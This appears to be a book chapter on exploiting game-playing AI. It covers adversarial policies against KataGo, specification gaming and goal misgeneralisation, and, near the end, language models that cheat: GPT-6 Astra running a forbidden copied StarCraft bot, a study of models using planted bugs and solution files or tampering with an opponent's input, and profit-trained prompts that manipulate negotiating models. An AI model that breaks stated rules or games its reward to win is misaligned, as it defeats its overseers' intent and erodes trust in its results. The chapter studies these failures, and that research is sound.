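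The adversary gains most from a small change in its own behaviour that makes the victim do something very different. If a slightly different pose shifts the victim's action by 0.5 and its observation by 0.1, the term is worth 0.4λ. The weight λ rises when the victim's choice depends heavily on what its opponent is doing, so the adversary concentrates on those moments.

To compute this, the adversary must predict the victim. The researchers assumed that the adversary could see the victim's observations and actions but not the victim's network, so they trained one network to imitate the victim and another to predict what the victim would see next. Replacing the imitation with the victim's real network made almost no difference, so hiding the network would not have helped the victim.

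In the blocking game, adversaries trained with the new method won about 60 percent of games on average, compared with about 50 percent for the older method. In a version of Pong, the new method's adversaries won 100 percent of games and the older method's won 90 percent. The new method also reached a 50 percent win rate in the blocking game after 11 million steps, while the older one needed 20 million. Setting λ from random importance scores lowered the win rate to about 40 percent, so the gain depended on choosing the right moments.

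The 50 percent for the older method is lower than the 86 percent that Gleave and colleagues reported for the same game. Much of the gap probably comes from how the results were summarized. Gleave and colleagues kept the best of five training runs, while Wu, Guo and colleagues averaged eight. The average is fairer for comparing methods, but a real adversary would train several times and use the best result.

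Members of the same team extended the attack to the strategy game StarCraft II in *Ruling StarCraft Game Spitefully* (Xing, Guo and colleagues). The paper also describes a sumo adversary that stays near the edge of the ring and lures its victim into falling out. In the four-legged version, the adversary could hardly ever win, so it got a draw by jumping out of the ring at the start. The rules declare a draw if a player leaves without touching its opponent.

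### The rules of Go that the attacks use

All these victims were robots of moderate skill. Go was a much harder test, and readers need only a few of its rules to follow the attacks.

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19 × 19 grid, and the stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, they remove the whole group from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both and a stone placed in either one has no liberties.

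A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules computers usually use, each player then scores a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point that only their stones surround. White also gets 6.5 points for moving second.

### How the adversary searches

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose KataGo as the target because it was the strongest publicly downloadable Go program. Their adversary could only place stones and pass, like any player. It also had grey-box access, meaning that it could put any position into KataGo's network and read the output, but could not see the numbers inside the network. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

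KataGo looks ahead with the kind of tree search that AlphaGo used. This search ordinarily assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that the searching program itself rates best. On KataGo's turns, the adversary's search instead samples a move from the probabilities given by KataGo's own network.

Suppose the adversary can set a trap with a single refutation, and KataGo's network plays that refutation 2 percent of the time. An ordinary search finds the refutation, assumes that the opponent will play it, and scores the trap at nearly 0. The adversary's search reaches the refutation in only 2 percent of its simulations and scores the trap at about 0.98, because it plans for the reply its victim will probably make rather than the strongest reply, which Shannon's program guarded against.

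The forecast is imperfect because KataGo also searches before it moves, so it plays better than its network alone. The researchers built a version that ran KataGo's complete search at every victim turn, but this multiplies the computation by the size of that search. In most experiments they used the version that forecasts from the network alone, with 600 simulations a move.

The adversary started with a random network that needed about one forty-eighth as much computation per position as KataGo's. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate its victim. Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo so that it had a chance of winning. They moved to later versions as it started winning, and finally increased the amount of search that KataGo could do.

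### The pass attack

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained this way won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's network playing without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computation that went into KataGo.

The adversary takes a small corner of the board and scatters a few stones across the rest, which KataGo otherwise controls. KataGo passes, as if the game were already won. The adversary passes too, the game ends, and the computer scores the board as it stands.

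Suppose KataGo's stones enclose 100 empty points and the adversary places a single stone among them. Human players would remove the stone as dead, but the Tromp-Taylor rules used by computers do not. The adversary of Timbers and colleagues also relied on this. The remaining 99 empty points now touch stones of both colours, so neither player scores them. KataGo's version of the rules removes stray stones automatically only where the surrounding group would survive even if its owner passed for the rest of the game. KataGo could have captured the stray stones in a few moves and won easily.

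In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent and predicted a win by about 135 points, but it lost by about 86 on average.

KataGo did lose to the pass attack under the rules it was set up to play. Some people objected that it passed only as a courtesy, as a human might well do in the same position. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its optional features for human-style play, and that it had trained on these rules and received them as an input. But this weakness matters much less than the one they found next, because it depends on a scoring convention and on KataGo using very little search. With 32 simulations a move, KataGo no longer lost to the pass attack.

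Crude tricks also worked at this level. A script that placed stones at random around the edge of the board won 45 percent of its games as White against the same network. An earlier KataGo network lost every game to that script and to another that played at random anywhere on the board.

### The cyclic attack

To see whether KataGo had a deeper weakness, the researchers barred it from passing too early and trained a new adversary from scratch. This took much more computing than training the earlier adversary. It used 2,223 days on a V100 (a data-centre graphics chip), or about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. A version from roughly halfway through, trained with 7.6 percent as much computing as KataGo, won 94 percent of its games against the modified KataGo using 4,096 simulations a move. The final version won 97.3 percent against ordinary KataGo at that setting.

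The attack gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the ring. In this simplified diagram, B is one of KataGo's black stones, W is one of the adversary's white stones, and the dots and numbers are empty points.

```
.  W  W  W  1  W  W  W  .
W  B  B  B  B  B  B  B  W
W  B  W  W  W  W  W  B  W
W  B  W  .  W  .  W  B  W
W  B  W  W  W  W  W  B  2
W  B  B  B  B  B  B  B  W
.  W  W  3  W  W  W  W  .
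```

The white group in the middle has two eyes, so Black can't capture it. Black's 20 stones surround it in a closed ring, and a second layer of white stones surrounds the ring. The ring has only three liberties, at 1, 2 and 3. After White plays at 1, Black needs to respond immediately, either by pushing out through 2 or 3 to join friendly stones beyond the diagram or by capturing some of the outer white stones. If Black plays elsewhere, White plays at 2. If Black plays elsewhere again, White fills the last liberty at 3 and captures all 20 stones. Black loses the 20 points those stones were worth, and White gains 20 for the empty points they leave, so the difference in score changes by 40.

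A person who has played Go for a few months would do the simple counting needed and save the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of such a game, and often did not predict a loss until one move before the capture.

Real games take longer, because the adversary has to get KataGo to build the ring. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the adversary played White and opened so badly that KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90 percent before move 10. On move 20, the adversary started a small group in KataGo's area. Players consider the group's shape dead because its inside is a two-by-two square, which cannot be divided into two eyes. Elsewhere the adversary played low along the edges and let KataGo take the centre. The researchers suspect that this helps later, since a player who is strong in an area feels free to ignore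 moves there.

At move 74, the adversary began using its apparently dead stones in an encirclement that took more than 100 moves. Meanwhile, KataGo's stones in the top left formed a group in a closed loop. One simple move would still have saved the group, but KataGo didn't play it, and on move 189 the adversary closed the last way out. KataGo played another 109 moves but could not recover.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

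David Wu, who wrote KataGo, offered an explanation in the comments on a 2023 blog post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. In each layer of KataGo's network, a point on the board can exchange information only with its neighbours. To count the liberties of a long chain, the network probably learned to pass running totals from stone to stone. A stone might receive a count of three from the east, add one liberty of its own, and pass a count of four to the west.

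This works on any chain with ends. On a ring, the total never reaches an end, so it keeps going round and counts the same liberties again. In the diagram, one lap would take about 20 steps. A network with 60 such steps could count the ring's three liberties three times and get nine, which would make a ring in serious danger look safe.

The network could learn a better method, but training did little to push it toward one. David Wu estimated that large rings of this kind occur in fewer than one in a thousand natural games, so the faulty method was almost always right. He was over 70 percent confident in the general explanation. The post's author doubted that it was complete, since KataGo solves other problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replied that those positions contain no large ring, which supports his account.

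The experiments also support this explanation. Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone so that the ring was broken. The correct score changed by at most a point and the best moves stayed the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the position dramatically differently. This is fairly convincing evidence that the ring causes the error. The details of the counting method remain a hypothesis.

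### What more search does

Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo becomes stronger than any human at about 128 simulations per move. They then tested how well more search would protect it.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so it could be off by about 12 points either way, but the trend is clear. More search helps KataGo, yet at 10 million simulations it needs more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer and still loses most of its games.

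Search helps so little because it judges new positions with the same faulty network. The network rates every position as safe while the ring is still on the board, so search finds the mistake only in lines that reach the capture. This resembles the horizon effect in older chess programs. The adversary also learned to set its traps earlier. KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture when it used moderate search, and 8.4 moves before when it used 10 million simulations.

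The researchers also returned to ten positions where KataGo had made its losing move after about 1,600 simulations. With 500,000 simulations, it found a correct move in eight of them. They then took five positions from games KataGo had lost using a million simulations and gave it a billion. It chose a losing move in all five.

### Other programs and human imitators

Tony Wang and colleagues ran the same adversary, without further training, against two other strong programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are small, but the adversary's search still assumed that it was playing KataGo, and the best human players almost never beat such programs. Wang calculated that a player who beat the world's top-ranked human 3.5 percent of the time would rank among the best 250 in the world.

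People were better than the adversary at using the method against other bots. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. According to the project's page *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a popular Go server. In the other game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

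Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 simulations a move. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096 simulations. Other players later used rings to beat several more programs, including the Chinese program FineArt. The fault appears in many independently built programs, so it probably comes from the kind of network and training they share.

His method has the same stages as the adversary's. He places a small group where the program will surround it, loosely encircles the surrounding stones, and fills their liberties while the program plays elsewhere. He also needs enough points on the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. This takes real skill at Go, though far less than beating KataGo in any other way, and *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* warns that most readers couldn't do it.

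Surprisingly, an early, much weaker version of KataGo lost to the adversary less often than later versions did. The researchers think that the early version played many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and that these sometimes saved its large groups even though it hadn't seen the danger. A stronger player skips those moves, so it has to judge correctly whether its groups are safe.

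### What it means that a beginner can beat the adversary

Tony Wang, who describes himself as a Go novice, played the cyclic adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also played the pass adversary twice and won by more than 250 points both times. The team ran the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month. It played more than 2,300 games there and settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human who plays it in the normal way, and novices beat the adversary. If the adversary had been a better Go player, it would have beaten the novices too. Wang and colleagues treat this circular result as the sign of a real attack, because training a stronger program for longer would also beat KataGo, but without revealing its blind spots.

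One weakness of the test is that the adversary's search assumed its human opponents would move like KataGo, which they don't. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have changed the result much, since the adversary already does poorly against versions of KataGo that differ from the one it trained on.

The circle also shows a limit of rating systems, which rank every player on a single scale. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1, so the adversary's 97.3 percent win rate against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo, which is itself far above the human champion. But the adversary's games on KGS put it at beginner level. No single rating fits both results, so a high rating is poor evidence that a player has no easily exploited weakness.

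### Two moves that change nothing

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for weaknesses without training an opponent. They took positions from recorded games, added one or two meaningless stones, and checked whether a program that had played the original position correctly now made an obvious mistake.

A move counts as meaningless if it does no more for a player's winning chances than passing. Most such moves put a stone inside territory that one side already owns. A strong version of the program, using 800 simulations, had to confirm that the added stones hadn't changed who was winning, that its earlier preferred move was still good, and that the victim's new choice was bad in both positions. These requirements make the victim's error easy for a person to recognise.

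In one example, KataGo correctly planned to capture a group of white stones near the bottom edge. With one stone added on the top edge and another on the bottom edge, it instead played to rescue four of its own stones, which were worth much less. In a set of games AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, adding two stones made KataGo play a losing move in 58 percent of games when it used 50 simulations. The method succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against networks without search. Amateur players who reviewed the examples agreed in 90 percent of cases that the program's move was clearly inferior.

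The 58 percent is a share of games, and the method could try many positions in each game, so it doesn't mean that KataGo goes wrong in 58 percent of positions. Fifty simulations is also fewer than Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo needs to be superhuman.

Wang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that nobody can use this attack in a real game, because it chooses the victim's moves as well. KataGo's network also takes recent moves as input, so the altered record implies that KataGo has just chosen to waste a turn. An adversary who could force such moves could simply make KataGo resign. The study therefore shows little about how to win at Go. It is better evidence about what the network learned, since a player who understood the position would ignore two stones that don't matter.

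### Is KataGo still superhuman?

The blog post's title claims that no Go program is superhuman, because people can now beat the strongest ones. Several readers objected. One called the title misleading because a program had found the winning strategy, with a training budget that was a large share of KataGo's, and people had only carried it out. The author replied that chess players prepare with computers all the time, and that someone who beats the world champion Magnus Carlsen with an opening found by a computer has still beaten Carlsen.

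The objector replied that millions of practice games against a perfect copy of Carlsen would make it doubtful that the winner deserved the credit. That's a fair point, but the program's owner loses the game either way. The author's stronger argument was that a weak player could not exploit Carlsen like this even with such preparation, since anyone who used a flaw in his play would need to be nearly as good as he is. This is hard to test, but it fits KataGo's loss to a player at beginner level. A human champion would also notice after a few losses, whereas a frozen program makes the same mistake every time.

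"Superhuman" is still a fair description of KataGo's results against opponents who play Go in the ordinary way, but not necessarily against every opponent. If a KataGo bot plays 1,000 people once each and loses only to the one who knows the cyclic attack, it wins 99.9 percent of its games. But if the bot's owner pays a prize for every loss and lets people play as often as they like, that one player can come back 1,000 times and, at Pelrine's rate of 14 wins in 15, collect about 933 prizes. The owner's losses then depend on the bot's most dangerous opponent, who decides how often to play.

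The worst case was also hard to find. KataGo had been public since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals used it constantly, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited rings before their attack. However, an attack needs to be found only once. The search for this one took a lot of computation, and Pelrine then learned the attack from game records.

KataGo remained vulnerable after the weakness was discovered. Its developer added ring positions to its training, but a new ring attack still won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 simulations per move, according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024).

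How far the result extends beyond Go is less certain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and a similar method used by Timbers and colleagues failed against their later chess agents. But before 2022, the same kind of evidence would have suggested that KataGo was not vulnerable either.

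## Does the fault lie in the stated objective or in what the agent learned?

KataGo was pursuing the right goal when it lost its ring-shaped groups of stones, but it misjudged how safe they were. Other game-playing agents have failed by doing very well on an objective that their designers chose badly. An agent can also fail because it learned to play correctly under one set of rules and then played under another.

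An agent's total reward often shows whether the fault lies in the stated objective or in what the agent learned. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with a badly chosen reward behaves in an unintended way but still collects a lot of reward. An agent that has learned the wrong goal plays skilfully but collects little, even if its designers chose the reward correctly.

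### Objectives that reward the wrong thing

The boat-racing agent that never completed its course is the standard example of a bad objective. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI had included the game in an internal set of racing games, assuming that a high score meant the agent had raced well.

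The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. Although it caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it averaged 20 percent more points than human players. Circling also scored more than completing the course normally could, so the agent was right by its own objective, and learning more about racing would not have made racing the higher-scoring choice.

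*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term, also known as reward hacking, as behaviour that meets an objective as written without producing the result its designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red brick upside down instead. In another, people judged a simulated hand from a video, and the hand hovered between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be grasping it.

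Krakovna and colleagues note that the same behaviour can count as success or failure. The circling boat is a good result for someone testing whether a learning method can maximise a given number. They also warn that a strong method may find a loophole that a weaker one misses, so the wording of the objective matters more as agents improve.

The Atari game Road Runner is a less clear case. The player flees from a coyote and earns points for eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learn to get themselves killed at a precise moment so that they repeat part of Level 1, where they earn more than they would on Level 2.

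The score is only partly to blame here, because Level 2 yields few points only for a player who hasn't mastered it. Saunders and colleagues say a human player would never get stuck this way. An agent that learned Level 2 properly could presumably score more by staying alive, so better learning might fix this problem.

Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent the deaths without changing the score. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched the agent, blocked every action that was about to kill it on Level 1, and penalised each attempt. The researchers then trained a network to take over the blocking. This worked until about 16 million frames into training, when the agent began moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The network had probably seen nothing like this, so it didn't intervene, and the death rate rose almost to that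 of an unsupervised agent. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the network's training examples and trained it again, which cut deaths by a factor of 20 but didn't end them. Dying still raised the agent's score whenever the network failed to recognise it, so the agent kept finding those cases through ordinary trial and error.

### Reward shaping

Reward shaping means adding smaller rewards for progress, such as OpenAI Five's rewards for gold and kills, to help an agent that would learn too slowly from the final result alone.

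Reward shaping was going wrong long before deep learning. *Examples of AI’s behaving badly*, an online collection, includes a simulated cyclist whose designers rewarded it for getting closer to its destination but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in tiny circles near the start. The collection also includes a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stay beside it and vibrate.

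Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in 1999 which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every position s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for positions nearer the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount that the agent applies to its other rewards. Moving to a position with a much higher potential pays, and moving back costs.

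To check that this is safe, add up the extra rewards along any route s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each one as usual:

γ[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ²[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ³[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γ²Φ(s₁) and the second −γ²Φ(s₁), so they cancel. The terms for every later position cancel in the same way. Only −γΦ(s₀) remains, provided that the potential is zero wherever the game can end and doesn't grow without limit. That number depends only on where the agent starts, so every strategy's total changes by the same amount and the best strategy is still the best.

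The reappearing coin, which was worth more to the agent than finishing, shows the difference. Suppose the discount is still 0.9 and the designers replace the coin's reward with a potential of 1.11 on its square and 0 everywhere else. Stepping onto the square gives a reward of 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1, just as the coin did. Stepping off gives −1.11, which is discounted to about −1 because it comes one step later. A round trip adds nothing, so the agent goes to the finish. Standing still on the square doesn't help either, because the agent loses 0.11 a step, and over an endless stay the discounted losses cancel the 1 it gained by arriving.

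The guarantee covers only the best strategy. The extra rewards still change how an agent behaves while it is learning, which is why designers use them. Potential-based rewards also cannot repair a bad objective. Krakovna and colleagues call the targets in CoastRunners a shaping reward, but according to OpenAI, the targets were the whole score and finishing the race earned nothing. If OpenAI had made the targets potential-based, every strategy would have been worth the same, and the boat would have had no reason to race.

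### A right reward and a wrong goal

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game whose reward is hard to fault. The character starts at the far left of a level full of enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting the coin at the far right. A program generates as many different levels as the designers want, so an agent can't succeed by memorising them.

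Langosco and colleagues trained agents on this game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The reward hadn't changed. During training, running to the right had always led to the coin, so the agents couldn't learn from the rewards which of the two mattered. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

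Counting collected coins can hide the problem, because many coins lie where the agent is running anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 percent of the altered levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value estimate. It was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference. They then made the wall at the end passable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there, but the agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. One part of the agent had learned to value the wall, another had learned to move right, and neither had learned about the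 coin. An adversary who relied on the published objective or the agent's value estimate would have predicted its behaviour wrongly, and would have done better by watching it play.

Another of their games gives an adversary more to exploit. The agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and it earns a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to take every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. Nobody was attacking this agent, but a rival who could drop useless keys in distant corners would have been able to lure it there.

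A little variety in training can help a great deal. When the coin was placed at random in 2 percent of training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Mazes required more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner, and it kept heading for the corner until the area where the cheese might appear was quite large.

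Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few revealing levels may not be enough. Suppose finding the cheese is worth 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one training maze out of 100. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. Real training is never perfect, and if it accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best, it can accept this mouse. More generally, they prove that the wrong goal can survive whenever revealing levels are no more common than the tolerance of the training. They do not predict how often this will happen.

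The proposed remedy is to train on regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible result on a given level. The corner-seeking mouse has no regret in ordinary mazes but a regret of up to 1 when the cheese is elsewhere. A second program chooses the mazes that cause the most regret, so it keeps moving the cheese until the mouse learns to follow it. If training gets within 0.02 of the best result on this measure, the mouse will also be within 0.02 of the best on any later mixture of those mazes. This guarantee assumes that the designers can generate the revealing mazes and reward the right thing in them. In experiments on small grids, existing methods of this type were better than training on random levels at preventing the agent from learning the wrong goal, but they didn't always succeed.

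### Different rules in training and in play

Langosco and colleagues changed a rule when they made the wall passable. Most mismatches between training and play are less obvious, and one in Go is disputed. KataGo lost to the pass attack through its own misjudgement, not because of an unfamiliar rule. The attack depends on a scoring convention that human players don't use, so it looks like a conflict between two sets of rules, but KataGo had trained under that convention.

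The cyclic attack shows that an agent with a correct objective can still be exploitable. The adversary captures a ring of stones, and a capture counts the same under every set of rules. KataGo's objective was to win, with a small weight on the margin, and that objective had no loophole. KataGo had also learned to pursue it, but misjudged which groups were safe, which Langosco and colleagues would class as a failure of capability.

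The mouse example shows why self-play didn't correct that belief. Large rings are so rare in natural games that an agent that misjudged every one would lose at most about one extra game in a thousand against copies of itself, so it would gain little by correcting the error. Against an adversary who builds a ring every time, the agent loses nearly every game because of the same error.

### How language models treat a stated goal

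A language model usually gets the goal of a game as a sentence in its instructions, and it may never have received a reward for that particular game. How it responds to that sentence depends on what it learned in training on other things.

On 2 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra broke the rules of StarSkirmish, a contest Kai McPheeters built to test how well language models write programs that play StarCraft: Brood War. Each model writes a bot in C++ and improves it. In the version Astra was playing, the bots climb through five levels of opponents, with the best human-written bots at the top. Bauer's *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot* reports that the models could practise against established bots, but the rules expressly barred them from reading those bots' source code.

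Playtech's *GPT-6 Astra nu a reușit să bată oamenii la StarCraft* gives the fullest account. Astra was competing against Claude Opus 5.5 and Pluto, a human-written bot, and couldn't get ahead. It downloaded Stardust, the top-rated human-written bot and one of those it was meant to beat, and began running it in place of its own bot. In Bauer's slightly different version, Astra built Stardust's code into its own program. McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue. Clubic's *GPT-6 Astra a tenté de tricher à StarCraft* reports that Astra's own bot was beating leading programs a few hours later.

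La Nación's *Pusieron a un bot de GPT-6 Astra a jugar al StarCraft* (2026) quotes McPheeters as writing that Astra "got frustrated", but Playtech rightly objects that there is no evidence of frustration. The contest ranked bots by their wins, a much better bot was available online, and nothing stopped the model from fetching it. Unlike the designers of the boat race, McPheeters had stated the missing condition, but this made no difference here because the model could ignore it.

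One incident can't show how common such behaviour is. In May 2026, Roth, Samanta and colleagues measured it in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting cheats in 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. Each model could play normally and also browse a mock set of files. A program recorded each use of a planted cheat, so nobody had to judge the model's intentions from a transcript. The researchers tested 12 models, each in runs of three consecutive games.

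| Planted cheat | Average share of runs in which models used it | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8–50% |
| A file with the opponent's private instructions | 17.5% | 0–60% |
| A hidden file with the solution | 12.7% | 0–56.3% |
| A file that adds text to what the opponent reads | 3.8% | 0–31.4% |

The overall average was 17.2 percent. In Wordle, for instance, the bug used letters from the secret word to fill out a guess that was too short. A model's rate for one cheat was a poor predictor of its rate for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the bugs least often, in 8 percent of runs, but it was by far the most likely to tamper with what its opponent read.

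In further experiments on five of the models, they generally cheated more as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six, and less when the answer was harder to find. In a series of ten Wordle games, they often played several before first cheating, and after that they almost always cheated again. Instructions to play fairly reduced cheating in every model but did not eliminate it. Threatening to replace a model if it lost made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under pressure.

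These figures probably overstate deliberate cheating. Opening the solution file counted as a cheat, although the instructions mentioned the files and didn't forbid reading them. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. However, some of the cheating was almost certainly deliberate, since several models described a bug in their written reasoning as something to exploit. In one Wordle game, a Gemini model rejected the short-guess bug because it broke the rules, but kept looking for where the secret word was stored.

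Both the wording of the goal and the training matter in these results. The 12 models played the same games from the same kind of instructions but behaved very differently, so much of the cause must lie in what each had learned. Forbidding cheats helped every time, though, so a more complete statement of the goal is still worth writing.

### Loopholes that somebody else sets out

The planted files are direct evidence that language models will use a loophole that another party has set up. To exploit this, an adversary would need a loophole that hurts the model that uses it. Roth and colleagues always planted the correct solution, and reading it reliably helped the models win. A false solution in the same place might make a model that trusted it lose, but their experiment doesn't show how often a model would check the solution first.

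The StarCraft incident suggests a similar trap. A rival who expected Astra to copy the best bot it could find might publish a strong one with a deliberate weakness against a particular opening. Nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone did this, and Astra chose Stardust without prompting. But the incident does show that Astra would copy a strong bot it found, which the trap depends on.

Real opponents have exploited some older programs. Zappa's operator, for example, declined a draw because he knew Rybka would rather give up a pawn than draw. For language models, the evidence from planted files is weaker, because researchers created them to measure behaviour and weren't trying to win a game.

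That study came closest to a contest when one model used another's goal against it. In a game about dividing two dollars, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the file containing its opponent's private instructions. It learned that the opponent needed only 50 cents for a bus fare and that the story about needing more was made up, so it proposed to keep $1.50. Knowing an opponent's objective didn't always help so clearly. Across the games, Roth and colleagues found that models often failed to win more by using cheats other than the solution file.

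## Can opponents exploit language models that play games?

Gemini 3.1 Pro learned its opponent's goal by opening a file that contained the opponent's private instructions. Most opponents don't have access to such a file, but they may not need it. A language model that plays a game receives its goal as text, and in many games it also reads messages from the other players, who can try to influence it with words as well as moves.

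### How a language model plays

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setup for a language model playing a game. On each turn, a program sends the model the current position and everything that has happened so far, as text. The model replies with one move in a fixed format. In chess, it gets no list of legal moves and loses if it fails four times in a row to give a legal move.

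In the poker matches, the researchers instructed the model to maximise its expected winnings, stay close to a strategy that nobody can exploit, and depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. They spelled this out because a model might otherwise protect its chips or play to entertain. Both players' cards become visible after every hand, and the model can reread all earlier hands in the 100-hand session, so it has plenty of evidence about its opponent's habits.

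Ten leading models of early 2026 played 900,000 hands of poker. GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, while GPT-5 mini lost 94.9, more than the maximum of 75 it would have lost by folding every hand. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents but came third because it won so much against those three. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which led in chess and was one of the two best at Werewolf, lost 15.2 big blinds per 100 hands. Skill in one game is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do in another. The results also don't show how much of a model's winnings came from reading its opponents rather than from playing better poker.

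An opponent can also exploit a language model through conversation. If the opponent says that the rules have changed, the model may accept the claim, whereas a chess engine has no way to receive it.

Models change quickly, and most of the experiments below used models from 2025 or earlier. The strongest target in the bargaining experiments was GPT-5.2. None of the experiments tested GPT-6 Astra, so it is still unknown how exploitable the best models of late 2026 are in these games.

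### An opponent trained only on its profit

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, had models play four economic games against an opponent that a search program had improved using only the opponent's profit. The players could exchange free-form messages for up to ten turns.

- In the bargaining game, two players split 100 points. Each has costs of 30, so a deal leaves 40 points of profit to share. Without a deal, both get nothing.
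- In the auction, two bidders each value an item at 30 and submit one sealed bid. The higher bidder wins and pays that bid.
- In the trade, a seller with a cost of 40 negotiates with a buyer who values the deal at 80.
- In the public project, each player gains 70 if their secret contributions add up to at least 100. Otherwise both get their money back.

The attacker was GPT-5.2 with a prompt on how to negotiate. The search program wrote three variations of each prompt, played them against the target, kept the four that earned the most, and repeated this for five rounds, trying at most about 60 prompts. Nobody labelled messages as deceptive or supplied examples of attacks. As in the attacks on KataGo, the target never changed.

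The researchers attacked six models. The table shows the attacker's average profit over 20 games, before and after the search, against two of them, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B did worst in all four games.

| Game | GPT-5.2, before | GPT-5.2, after | GPT-OSS-120B, before | GPT-OSS-120B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 20.25 | 39.10 | 20.50 | 65.00 |
| Auction | 7.62 | 16.80 | 12.20 | 29.15 |
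| Trade | 17.85 | 36.75 | 29.10 | 60.26 |
| Public project | 16.50 | 31.30 | 14.50 | 70.00 |

In every game except the auction, the players have at most 40 points of profit to share. An attacker that averages more than 40 has therefore pushed its target into deals worse than no deal. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker took 95 of the 100 points in the bargaining game. In the public project game, the attacker paid nothing, and the target paid the full 100 for something worth 70 to it.

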